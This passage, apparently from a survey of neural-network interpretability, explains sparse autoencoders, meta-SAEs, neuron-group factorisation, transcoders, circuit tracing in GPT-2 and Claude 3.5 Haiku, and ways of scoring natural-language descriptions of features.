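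The features of a small SAE also have problems. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a finding by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso that an SAE restricted to too few active features mixes correlated features. If scientists and universities usually appear in the same texts, a single "academic" direction might cover both, and the meta-SAE could include that direction as one component of the Einstein feature.

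Another approach is to discourage combinations during training. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an SAE alongside a small meta-SAE, and penalised the SAE when the meta-SAE could easily reconstruct its decoder vectors. In GPT-2 large, this reduced a measure of blending between features by 7.5%. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an SAE trained alone. The improvement is modest, and a vector that is hard to split with a meta-SAE isn't necessarily one that functions as a unit in the network.

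A more direct test is to edit the parts and see what the network does. In an informal case study, some of the meta-SAE researchers edited GPT-2's features for Tokyo and Paris. Replacing the whole "Tokyo" feature with "Paris" changed all the facts they checked. Swapping only certain meta-features made the model favour French and the euro for Tokyo without moving the city to another country or continent, which is finer control than the original features gave. But even after trying every combination of meta-features, the researchers could make only some of the edits they wanted. One edit that moved Tokyo to France used a meta-feature for words ending in "-us".

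### Building features from groups of neurons

Neurons have an advantage over learned directions because nobody doubts that the network contains them. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, therefore describe features as weighted groups of neurons. They record the activations of an MLP layer in a table A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as

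A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, and gives the weight of every neuron in the group. Y gives the amount of each feature in each token. The amounts can't be negative, as in the factorisation that Colin and colleagues used, but the neurons' weights can be. This is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF). The procedure also sets all but the largest weights in each column to zero.

Shafran and colleagues then factorised the features themselves, allowing fewer columns each time, so that features with similar neurons merged, the reverse of feature splitting. When they did this in GPT-2 Small with sentences about units of time, features for single days merged into broader ones such as "weekend", and finally into "day of the week".

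In the factorisation, the features for the seven days shared a core of neurons, and each day also had some neurons of its own. To find out what these groups do, the researchers gave GPT-2 Large the words "I think that", amplified one group at a time, and measured the change in the model's logits, the scores from which it calculates the probability of each next token. Some of the results were:

| Neurons amplified | Monday | Thursday | Saturday | Sunday |
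|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared core | +5.8 | +5.8 | +5.4 | +4.7 |
| Monday's own | +2.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Thursday's own | −0.9 | +4.5 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Saturday's own | −0.2 | −0.7 | +2.4 | +0.7 |
| Sunday's own | −0.4 | −2.0 | −0.8 | +2.6 |

The core promoted every day, while a day's own neurons promoted that day and mostly suppressed the others. If the effects added up, amplifying the core together with Monday's own neurons would raise Monday by 7.8 and Thursday by 4.6. The researchers amplified the groups separately, so we can't confirm this from the table.

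Shafran and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that feature splitting reflects how the model builds specific features, and need not be a by-product of SAE training. This is better evidence than a resemblance between vectors, because the researchers intervened on the parts and observed different effects. But the days of the week are an unusually tidy family of concepts. Reducing the number of columns also forces features to merge, whether or not the network has a broader concept. The researchers used fewer than 500 features, far fewer than a typical SAE has. Finally, the experiment tests how the neurons affect the output, not what activates them.

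### Trying out the parts one at a time

Another informal experiment tested decomposition using input text. If "Einstein" consists of "German", "physicist" and "famous", text about any one of these might activate the feature. A researcher took random SAE features from layer 20 of a small Google language model and asked ChatGPT to name five components of each feature and write three phrases illustrating each component. About 35% of the features activated on all five components, about a third activated on none of the phrases, and the others activated on only some components. One of these others, labelled as covering historical and political context in Denmark, activated mainly on text about war, especially the German occupation.

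Some of these failures are weak evidence about the features. For example, one feature probably fires on curly braces, but ChatGPT wrote sentences about braces that didn't contain any. The experiment was also small, and it tested components that a language model had guessed from a label rather than parts found in the feature's vector.

The test can also reject a correct decomposition, because a feature can depend on several parts without responding to any of them alone. For example, an "Einstein" feature that computes ReLU(German + physicist + famous − 2), where each part is 0 or 1, fires only when all three parts are present, so it would fail the test. A feature that fires on any mention of Germany, physics or fame would pass, though it would hardly be a feature for Einstein. Testing the phrases in combination, as in the table for units A, B and C, would distinguish the two features.

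### Concepts chosen to add up

Researchers can also look for vectors that combine well. In *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024) call two concept vectors compositional if a positively weighted sum of them gives the vector for both concepts together. For example, the vectors for "white bird" and "small bird" should combine to give the vector for "small white bird". They found that vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, could identify white birds and small birds separately, but adding them did not give the vector for small white birds.

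They first checked that suitable vectors exist in CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space. They averaged CLIP's vectors for pictures of a single red object to get a "red" vector, and did the same for each of the other colours and each shape. After they subtracted the overall average, every colour vector was nearly perpendicular to every shape vector, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.19. The colour vectors were not perpendicular to one another; red and green, for example, had a cosine of −0.49.

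The value for red and green is partly a result of subtracting the overall average. If the three colours are equally common, the subtraction makes their vectors add up to zero, and three vectors of equal length that add up to zero have pairwise cosines of exactly −0.5. The subtraction doesn't force colours to be perpendicular to shapes, so that result is more informative about CLIP.

Stein and colleagues built this arrangement into a method called Compositional Concept Extraction:

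1. Find a small set of dimensions in which the images form distinct clusters, for example by colour.
2. Record the centre of each cluster as a concept.
3. Remove those dimensions from all the image vectors, and repeat the process to find another group of concepts, such as shapes.

The third step guarantees that concepts from different groups are perpendicular. For the coloured objects, the concepts had an average cosine of 0.99 with the vectors calculated from the labels, compared with 0.75 for ordinary dictionary learning. In bird photographs, the method found a concept for birds in people's hands, which the dataset does not label. Adding this concept to the one for white birds retrieved pictures of white birds in hands.

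The method's measured advantage was smaller on photographs. Stein and colleagues tested how well the scores for two concepts predicted whether an image had both. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their method scored 1.00 for the coloured objects but 0.65 for the bird photographs, slightly below the 0.66 of principal component analysis. Its individual bird concepts were still closer to the vectors from the labels than any other method's were. The method seems to work best when images are made up of independent attributes, as in a set of artificial coloured shapes. Stein and colleagues point out that "hot" plus "dog" doesn't mean "hot dog", and that a flat list of concepts cannot distinguish a "(small blue) car" from a "small (blue car)".

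### What a sum leaves out

The order of terms in a sum makes no difference, and this limits what a directional decomposition can express. A blue circle beside a red square gives

blue + circle + red + square

and so does a blue square beside a red circle. Working out which properties belong together is known as binding. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) measures it by how much a representation reveals about which objects are present, as opposed to which features are. If the two scenes are equally likely, the sum reveals all four features with certainty but leaves one bit of uncertainty about the objects, the same as an unseen coin toss. Unit A, which adds "blue" and "square", fired by mistake on the first of these scenes for the same reason.

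Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck perched on a capybara. Adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector gives the same result as for a capybara perched on a duck. They review several ways in which a network could preserve the difference. The simplest is to transform each vector according to its role before adding. If duck is (1, 0) and capybara is (0, 1), a network could write whatever is on top in the first two of four positions and whatever is underneath in the last two:

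duck on capybara = (1, 0, 0, 1)

capybara on duck = (0, 1, 1, 0)

An SAE trained on such vectors would probably find two duck features, (1, 0, 0, 0) for a duck on top and (0, 0, 1, 0) for one underneath. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. The two vectors are perpendicular, so no decomposition into shared directions would show that both are about ducks. A researcher would see this immediately from the features' activating examples, but to discover it from the vectors, they would have to find the transformation that turns one into the other.

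Echo features could also complicate edits. Suppose a network uses one direction to represent that the current word is toxic and another to represent that the previous word was. A probe that detects toxic text may find only the second direction. Removing that direction would leave the first untouched, so it might not prevent toxic output even if the direction predicts it well.

Other ways of binding would cause bigger problems. A network could give every ordered pair of features its own direction, but 1,000 features would make a million possible pairs, most of them too rare for an SAE to learn. Alternatively, it could attach the same arbitrary tag to things that belong together, such as a name and a country, like an ID number in a database. Feng and Steinhardt found signs of such tags in language models. Because the tags have no fixed meaning, neither activating examples nor a list of parts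 would explain them. Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural, and it is still unclear how often trained networks use each of these mechanisms.

### When two features do more together

Treating a feature as a sum also assumes that each part contributes the same amount regardless of the other parts. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) challenges this assumption with the example of "surprise", which suggests joy alongside "birthday" but anxiety alongside "diagnosis".

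To look for such effects, Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 features on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, a small language model. He then trained a second model to predict the SAE's errors from its features. One part of the second model added up a separate contribution from each feature. The other part used products of pairs of features, which are zero unless both features are active. Together they reduced the reconstruction error by 23%, but the additive part accounted for 95.5% of that reduction.

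Claflin used another SAE to extract 7,500 "integration features" from the second model and tested some of them with a 2×2 design, which crosses formal or informal language with emotional or neutral language. If the effects add up, emotion makes the same difference in both styles, so

(formal emotional − formal neutral) − (informal emotional − informal neutral) = 0

Any other value is an interaction. If changing a feature shifts the logits in these four categories by 3, 1, 2 and 0, the interaction is (3 − 1) − (2 − 0) = 0. If the third value is −2 instead, it is (3 − 1) − (−2 − 0) = 4. Claflin set one integration feature to different strengths and measured the effect on sets of words such as "perhaps" (formal and neutral) and "totally" (informal and emotional). The interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.027).

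This is weak evidence, because Claflin had chosen the feature for its unusually strong response to the two distinctions. Later layers could also produce an interaction in the output even if the features simply add up in the middle layer. Claflin found no interaction when changing the additive part in the same way, which makes this explanation less likely. But the whole result comes from one small model and needs repeating.

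The integration features are also hard to explain from examples. Their top activating examples were mostly the word "that" and closing brackets, with no visible pattern, even though changing at least one of these features measurably affected the output.

### The parts of a vector and the parts of a computation

An accurate decomposition shows which features are related in meaning, and in what respect. A researcher can also use it to predict how an edit will change the layer's activations. If the decoder vector for "blue square" is (0.6, 0.8) along the "blue" and "square" directions, forcing the feature from 0 to 10 raises the reading for "blue" by 6 and the reading for "square" by 8. The effect on the output depends on whether later layers use those two directions.

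A thought experiment from a discussion among interpretability researchers shows why they might not. Imagine a network that draws animals on request. Its first half turns the request into fifty numbers for traits such as furriness and tail length, and its second half draws from these numbers alone. An SAE trained on the second half might well learn "giraffe" and "elephant" features, because using one active feature per animal is sparser than using fifty. Each feature would have perfect activating examples, but the second half would contain no step that uses the concept of a giraffe. Someone who set the fifty numbers correctly could make it draw a unicorn, even if it had never drawn one.

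Splitting the "giraffe" vector could reveal furriness and tail length, or it could equally well reveal "African animal" and "zoo animal" if those directions helped rebuild many of the animal vectors from only a few parts. The vectors alone don't show which set the drawing process uses. This example is extreme because the network has only one task. A language model has a vast number of tasks and works on few of them at a time, so a dictionary of limited size may not have room for every combination within each task. The dictionary's features may therefore be closer to the variables the model uses.

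A meta-SAE splits only a feature's decoder vector, so it doesn't explain why the feature fires. For example, suppose units A and B both write (0.6, 0.8), but only A computes its activation from the features "blue" and "square". A meta-SAE would split both units' vectors into "blue" and "square".

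## Tracing a feature to the earlier features that compute it

To tell units A and B apart, a researcher has to follow the network's weights back from each unit to the earlier features that feed it.

### A car from windows, body and wheels

Researchers first traced features to earlier features in image networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect them, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. One of their examples is a car detector in Inception, which the network builds from earlier detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. The circuit for detecting dogs is longer. One route detects heads facing left, another detects heads facing right, and a later layer combines them into a detector for heads in any pose.

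A large positive weight from the wheel detector to the car detector suggests that silencing the wheel detector would weaken the car detector. This method requires one neuron for wheels and one for cars, so that a single weight connects them. Soon after the car detector, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons, an arrangement called superposition, and from then on no single weight connects the car feature to any other.

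### Why MLP layers get in the way

A language model keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with MLP layers. Because the outputs add up, researchers can easily work out how much each layer contributed to the vector. Tracing a feature through an MLP layer is harder, because an SAE feature is usually spread over many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

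Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give an example of what this prevents. Suppose a researcher deletes a feature for Polish surnames on one input, and a feature after the MLP layer stops activating. She still doesn't know whether a feature for English surnames could also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires when the later feature doesn't.

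Unit A, which computes ReLU(b + s − 1), has the same problem on a small scale. On a blue square, lowering b by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1. On a red circle, raising b by 0.1 has no effect, because b + s − 1 is still below zero. The measured connection between b and the unit is therefore 1 on the blue square and 0 on the red circle. A simple rule can cover both pictures for one ReLU, but there is no manageable rule for thousands of neurons. Averaging the measurements over many inputs would hide what happened on each one.

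A transcoder avoids this by imitating the whole MLP layer with features that each have a single ReLU. If x is the vector entering the layer, the transcoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

where z lists the features' activations, each row of W_enc is a feature's encoder vector, each column of W_dec is its decoder vector, and the b's are constants. Training minimises

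‖MLP(x) − output‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the error in imitating the layer, and the second is the penalty on total activation that many SAEs also use. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 numbers, and Dunefsky and colleagues used 32 times as many features, or 24,576.

They found transcoders about as good as SAEs in other respects. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder raised the model's loss no more than using an SAE with a similar number of active features. A rater who didn't know which features came from which method judged 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features interpretable. The loss comparison may slightly favour transcoders, because the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both.

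### How much one feature contributes to another

The later feature's activation is ReLU(e · x + c), where e is its encoder vector, x is the residual stream entering its layer, and c is a constant. The dot product e · x multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. Since x is the sum of everything the earlier layers wrote, e · x is also a sum, with one term for each thing written. An earlier transcoder feature with activation a and decoder vector d wrote a × d, so its term is

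contribution = e · (a × d) = a × (d · e)

The activation a depends on the input, but the dot product d · e depends only on the weights, so a researcher can calculate it without running the model.

Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, and a "blue square" feature has the encoder vector (2, 1) and the constant −4. It might receive the following contributions on one picture (all the numbers are invented):

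| Earlier feature | Decoder vector | Connection, d · e | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Square | (0.5, 1) | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Lettering | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The contributions add up to 5, and the constant of −4 reduces this to an activation of 1. Deleting "blue" changes the total to 2 − 4 = −2, so the feature becomes inactive. Deleting "square" has the same effect, while deleting "lettering" raises the activation to 2. The connections also show that lettering suppresses the feature, which a formula containing "AND NOT sign" could only suggest.

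The formula for a contribution leaves out the constant and the ReLU, neither of which affects how an active feature's input divides into contributions. It also leaves out the model's rescaling of the vector before each layer, which Dunefsky and colleagues treat as multiplication by a fixed number that they measure on the input.

### Through attention heads and back to words

A feature can also depend on earlier words. Each attention layer consists of several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a score for how much to take from it. The head multiplies that token's vector by a fixed table of weights, W_OV, and adds the result, scaled by the score, to the current token's vector. The contribution of an earlier token with vector x′ is therefore

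score × (W_OVᵀ e) · x′

where W_OVᵀ is the table with its rows and columns swapped. The vector W_OVᵀ e plays the role of an encoder vector at the earlier token, so a researcher can take its dot product with the decoder vectors of features there. If an "open bracket" feature at that token has an activation of 2, its connection through the head is 3 and the score is 0.5, it contributes 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3.

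Tracing a feature back far enough leads to the tokens. Each token enters the residual stream as a fixed vector, its embedding. The dot product of e with each of the more than 50,000 embeddings shows how strongly the corresponding token would directly activate the feature. Dunefsky and colleagues call the list of these dot products a de-embedding. For one early feature, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". The researchers concluded that the feature generally fires on Polish surnames, although "oglu" is Turkish and "chenko" Ukrainian.

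To find a circuit, their program starts with one feature on one token and calculates how much each earlier feature and attention head contributes to it. It keeps the few largest contributors, repeats the process for each of them, and joins the resulting paths into a graph.

### Identifying a feature without reading its examples

A researcher who has already seen a feature's activating examples may notice only the parts of a circuit that fit them. To avoid this, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what randomly chosen features responded to while the text of the examples was hidden. They followed three rules:

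1. They could not look at the words of any prompt, and could refer to prompts and tokens only by number.
2. They could run the model on these hidden prompts and examine the activations and circuits.
3. They could use anything that depends only on the weights, including de-embeddings.

One of the features was number 355 in the transcoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, which has twelve layers numbered from 0. Its activation exceeded 11 on only 11 of the first 12,800 prompts. The researchers chose one of these, prompt 5701, where its activation was 11.91 at token 37.

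They began with the contributions from token 37 itself. Two strong ones came from layer-0 features whose top tokens were all variants of a semicolon. A layer-6 feature also contributed, and its strongest connections were to the same two features. Token 37 was therefore probably a semicolon.

The other contributions came from earlier tokens through attention heads. At token 36, a feature's top tokens were years such as 1973, 1971 and 1967. At token 35, a layer-6 feature had strong connections to two layer-0 features, one for endings such as "kowski" and "owicz" and the other for names such as Burnett and Hawkins. At token 31, a feature's top token was an open bracket. The researchers now had an open bracket, some unidentified tokens, a surname, a year and a semicolon.

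They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in academic citations. A second hidden prompt had the same bracket, year and semicolon, and also involved a feature whose top tokens included "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". They then read the examples and found that prompt 5701 contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)" and that the other top examples were also semicolons in references.

The researchers got one detail slightly wrong, since token 35, which they took for the surname, was probably the comma after it. Features at tokens 32 and 34 had pointed to "P" and "ck", so tokens 31 to 37 were probably "(", "P", "oe", "ck", a comma, "1969" and the semicolon. The circuit had no comma feature, so the researchers checked whether the comma mattered by comparing "(Leisman, 1976;" with "(Leisman 1976;". The activations were 12.48 and 12.13, so the comma made little difference.

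### Successes and failures

Layer-0 features tend to respond to single tokens, so seeing which ones are active can reveal much of the hidden text. In the "restricted" studies, the researchers therefore also barred themselves from looking at how active these features were on the prompt. Their main text mentions nine studies in one place and eight in another, but the appendix lists nine, seven of them restricted:

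| Feature | Rules | Guess from the circuit | Interpretation from the examples | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355 | Blind | Semicolons in academic citations | Same | Success |
| 1447 | Restricted | The single token "All" | Same | Success |
| 6569 | Restricted | "Told" or "said" in an interview | Same | Success |
| 4911 | Restricted | "Though" or "although" at the beginning of a clause | Same | Success |
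| 6414 | Restricted | Largely uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | Same | Success |
| 235 | Blind | Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| 2725 | Restricted | Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal language | Not offering or providing things in general | Mostly a success |
| 479 | Restricted | Phrases like "with a total estimated" | Depends on the local context | Failure |
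| 9030 | Restricted | "Biology" as a subject of study | Scientific subjects, including chemistry and economics | Failure |

Five successes and two near misses are impressive for people who had read none of the text. They could hardly have guessed "semicolons in academic citations" by luck. The success for feature 6414 is less convincing, since "largely uninterpretable" is an easy description to match.

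The two guesses failed for different reasons. The guess for feature 9030 was too narrow. For feature 479, the researchers studied three prompts and found connections to words such as "estimated", "annual" and "revenue". Many of the strongest examples fit their guess, but weaker ones were quite different. The researchers had traced only prompts that activated the feature strongly, so they still had the usual problem of relying on the highest activations, even though the text was hidden.

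The activating examples were also the standard for judging guesses. If they suggested the wrong interpretation, a correct guess from the circuit would count as a failure. The studies are therefore good evidence that the two methods often agree, but they can't show which method is right when the two disagree.

### Predicting what happens without a part

A researcher can use a traced circuit to identify parts to remove and to predict the effect of removing them, which was the third of the five what-if questions. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues made many such predictions in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using cross-layer transcoders. Each feature in these transcoders reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, which shortens the circuits.

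In one prompt, the researchers asked the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. The circuit had separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. On the last-digit route, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activated a "6 + 9" feature, which activated features for sums ending in 5. The researchers then reversed the sign of the activations of the features for the 6. As they expected from the circuit, this suppressed the last-digit route and left most of the size route intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the features for the 9, the model answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would have given a last digit of 2. The circuit was therefore not always enough to predict which digit would replace the 5.

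The "6 + 9" feature also has a role that its examples did not make clear. Ameisen and colleagues first thought it was a feature for sums ending in 5, because such sums followed the text that activated it. They then tested every addition of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that 7 + 8, which also ends in 5, doesn't activate it. The correction came from this complete set of inputs, not from the weights.

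The model needs such an intermediate feature because it can't detect a particular sum in one step. A feature that adds a contribution from each number and applies one ReLU can't fire on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 without also firing on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. For the same reason, a single neuron reading a compositional code can't pick out only black circles and white triangles.

Dunefsky and colleagues traced a circuit back to the causes of its features and forward to their effects. They gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which it should complete with a number above 37. Certain features in layer 10 received the starting year through one attention head and made later years more likely as completions and earlier years less likely. The model kept most of its performance when the researchers switched off all but a few features. When they kept neurons instead, it needed many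 more of them to do as well. However, adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, apparently because that feature promoted all the years about equally.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph on many pairs of features. For each pair, they compared the strength of the graph's link from the earlier feature to the later one with the effect of deleting the earlier feature in the real model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph had ordered all the effects correctly. Tracing therefore gives useful but far from perfect predictions of what deleting a feature will do.

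### Why the model looked there

Both teams treat the attention scores as fixed. Their circuits show what information an attention head moved, but not why it took the information from a particular token.

The graph can leave out the most interesting part of a computation, such as why an attention head attends to a particular word. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts, the text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt". Haiku correctly predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that a head attends to that word because "Aunt" came before it. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks option B as correct, but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945.

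The deletion experiments also held the attention scores at their original values, so a deletion that would normally change where an attention head attends could appear to have little effect.

### Large connections that do nothing

The dot product d · e is the same for every input, so it could describe the model's general behaviour, but a large connection may never matter. Because features in superposition overlap, almost any two of them have some connection. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections to a feature that promotes the names of games, many were with features that had no clear relation to games, which they attribute to interference.

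Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found clear cases of interference weights in a one-layer model. When the current token is "IN", the largest direct connection promotes "utions" as the next token. This combination never occurs in the training text, so the connection can only make predictions worse. It remains because other parts of the model normally outweigh it. Some of the largest connections were useful, such as those from a feature for Chinese text to parts of Chinese characters, so researchers can't simply ignore large weights either.

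One remedy is to average over a dataset. If aᵢ is the activation of the earlier feature and aⱼ that of the later one, Ameisen and colleagues calculate

averaged connection = (d · e) × average(aᵢaⱼ) / average(aⱼ)

Averaging reduces a connection of 5 to 0 if the earlier feature is never active at the same time as the later one, and raises a connection of 1 to 2 if the earlier feature's activation is 2 whenever the later one is active. The list for the game feature made much more sense after this correction.

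But the averages bring back some of the weaknesses of examples. They depend on the dataset, and a tiny connection can look important just because the two features often occur together. They also miss suppression. If lettering always suppressed the blue-square feature, the two would never be active together, so the averaged connection would be 0 despite the suppression.

Turner and colleagues instead measured how much each connection changes the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. But writing out all the connections had expanded the model from 2.9 million weights to about 331 million, and in a random sample, nearly half of them improved the predictions on average. Even without the interference, tens of millions of connections remain to be explained. The researchers suspect that choosing better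 features would help more than improving how the connections are filtered.

### A substitute that works differently

A traced circuit describes the transcoders and only indirectly the model, and the two may differ inside as units A and B do.

The blind studies contain two signs of this. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders, the citation feature's activation on "(Leisman, 1976;" fell from 12.48 to 4.86. The "caught" feature's activation fell from 19.97 to 16.45 on "He was caught" but rose from 0.81 to 9.00 on "He caught the ball". The original model distinguishes the two uses of "caught" much more sharply than the transcoder version does, so a circuit made of transcoder features can't fully explain the difference.

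Ameisen and colleagues measured the problem more systematically. When they replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with their transcoder, the substitute chose the same next token as the original model on about half of their test prompts. They therefore add an error term to each prompt's graph so that the substitute's activations match the model's exactly on that prompt. The substitute may still react differently to changes, so they changed features in both systems and compared the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The errors grew considerably over further layers, so predictions about nearby effects are more reliable than predictions about distant ones.

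The simplification that makes cross-layer transcoders easier to read can also make them less faithful to the model. When the model processes the word "Copenhagen" in an analogy about capitals, ordinary transcoders show a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that activate one another over several layers. The cross-layer version replaces the chain with a few features in layer 1. If the model uses the chain, the simpler graph is wrong about how the model works.

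### Naming the parts

The features in a circuit are at first identified only by number, so a researcher still has to find out what each one responds to. In the blind studies, people named features from lists of tokens, deciding, for example, that a list containing "kowski" and "chenko" meant surnames. This is easiest near the input. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and Ameisen and colleagues label them mainly from activating examples, with help from the tokens these features promote and the other features they connect to. Two newer methods, WeightLens and CircuitLens, use such connections more systematically to describe features.

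An explanation by parts therefore often includes explanations by examples, along with their mistakes. Ameisen and colleagues admit that their labels are usually much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature fires. For instance, they label some features as promoting a particular word. But when they collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all twelve, so each feature apparently covers only certain uses of the word.

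### Grouping features that fire together

The graphs are also very large. Even after Ameisen and colleagues remove the less important parts, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. They make it readable by grouping related features by hand, which is slow and requires judgement. None of the automatic methods they tried could replace this step.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, propose a way to form groups automatically. They used SAE features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and proceeded as follows:

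1. They ran a prompt, such as one asking for the capital of China, and kept the five most active features at each token in each layer.
2. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations over the tokens of the prompt had a correlation above 0.9.
3. They removed features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in general text.
4. They treated each remaining set of linked features as a module.

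When Deng and colleagues deleted modules, usually only two or three had a large effect on the answer. In the capital prompt, one stood for China and another for capital cities. The researchers then deleted one module and amplified another on questions worded differently from those that had produced the modules. Replacing the China module with the Nigeria module changed the answer from "Beijing" to "Abuja". Also replacing the capital module with the language module changed it to "English", Nigeria's official language.

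| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

These are the average shares of attempts that produced the intended answer. The verb results suggest that some modules did not represent what the researchers thought. When they tried to get the past tense of "sink", the model sometimes answered "sought" or "slid", so the module involved may have represented words beginning with "s".

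The modules make a large set of features manageable and are useful for controlling the model. But they don't show how one feature activates another, because the links come from correlations, not weights. The test for a link is also fairly weak, because most prompts are short. If two features are each active only on the word "China", their correlation over the prompt is exactly 1, whether or not one activates the other.

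The modules are also hard to name from the descriptions of their features. None of the modules from prompts about Spain contained a feature whose description mentioned Spain, and some modules for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland. For the country facts, Deng and colleagues therefore identified the modules by deleting them and observing how the model's answers changed. When they deleted the China module, the model named the capitals of other countries, such as Madrid and Warsaw.

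## How explanations are tested

Deng and colleagues had to delete their modules to find out what the modules stood for, because the descriptions of the features were little help. Those descriptions may have been wrong, or they may have correctly said when the features fire but left out what they do. To find out, researchers have to use a description to predict something they have not yet measured. In most published tests they predict activations, and in some they predict how the output will change after an edit. If an explanation also names a feature's parts, they can predict how changing those parts will affect the feature.

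### Predicting when a feature fires

Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, then scored the descriptions by simulation. To simulate a neuron, GPT-4 reads its description and guesses its activation at each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. Correlation ignores scale, so if the real activations at four tokens are 0, 0, 4 and 0, guesses of 0, 0, 10 and 0 get a perfect score of 1. Guesses of 0, 0, 10 and 10 get about 0.58.

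A wrong description can also get a perfect score, as Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) show in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues used ten texts for each score, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. The mistake can affect the score only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of the five random texts contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

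In 2024 the research group EleutherAI tried two cheaper methods, detection and fuzzing. In detection, a language model judge reads a description of the feature and several texts, then predicts which texts activate the feature. The activating texts come from ten levels of activation, not just the highest. In fuzzing, every text activates the feature, but some have markers around the wrong tokens, and the judge must identify which markings are correct. This is meant to catch a judge that recognises the right texts for the wrong reason. The judges were very poor at spotting the wrong markings.

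Detection and fuzzing scores together correlated with simulation scores at 0.61. Simulation needed about 24,000 prompt tokens for five texts, while the newer methods needed fewer than 800.

A detection score depends heavily on which non-activating texts the judge sees. EleutherAI uses the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose we test it on ten texts. Five activate it:

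- Please don't stop singing.
- Don't stop now.
- I don't stop for lunch.
- The rain won't stop.
- She won't stop laughing.

The other five are random sentences about topics such as recipes and football, and none contains "stop". A judge given the description "the word stop" will classify all ten correctly, even though the description is too broad. Suppose we replace the random sentences with near misses: "The bus stop was empty", "Stop the car", "He asked them to stop", "Please don't go" and "It won't start". The judge will wrongly accept the first three.

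| Description | Correct on activating texts | Correct on random texts | Score | Correct on near misses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 70% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 80% | 5 of 5 | 80% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 5 of 5 | 100% |

With random texts, the description that is too broad scores the same as the correct one and higher than the one that is too narrow, but with near misses the broad description scores lowest. Random texts are a particularly weak test for large SAEs, whose features are often very specific.

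Another way to catch descriptions that are too broad is to have a language model write new texts that fit the description, and count how many activate the feature. If a feature activates on "stop" only after words like "don't" and "won't", but the description is just "the word stop", the model might write "Stop the car", which wouldn't activate the feature. EleutherAI found that many descriptions failed to produce activating texts. But this method misses descriptions that are too narrow. If the description were "stop after don't", every text that fit it would activate the feature, so the test wouldn't show that the feature also activates after "won't".

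### Harder texts in practice

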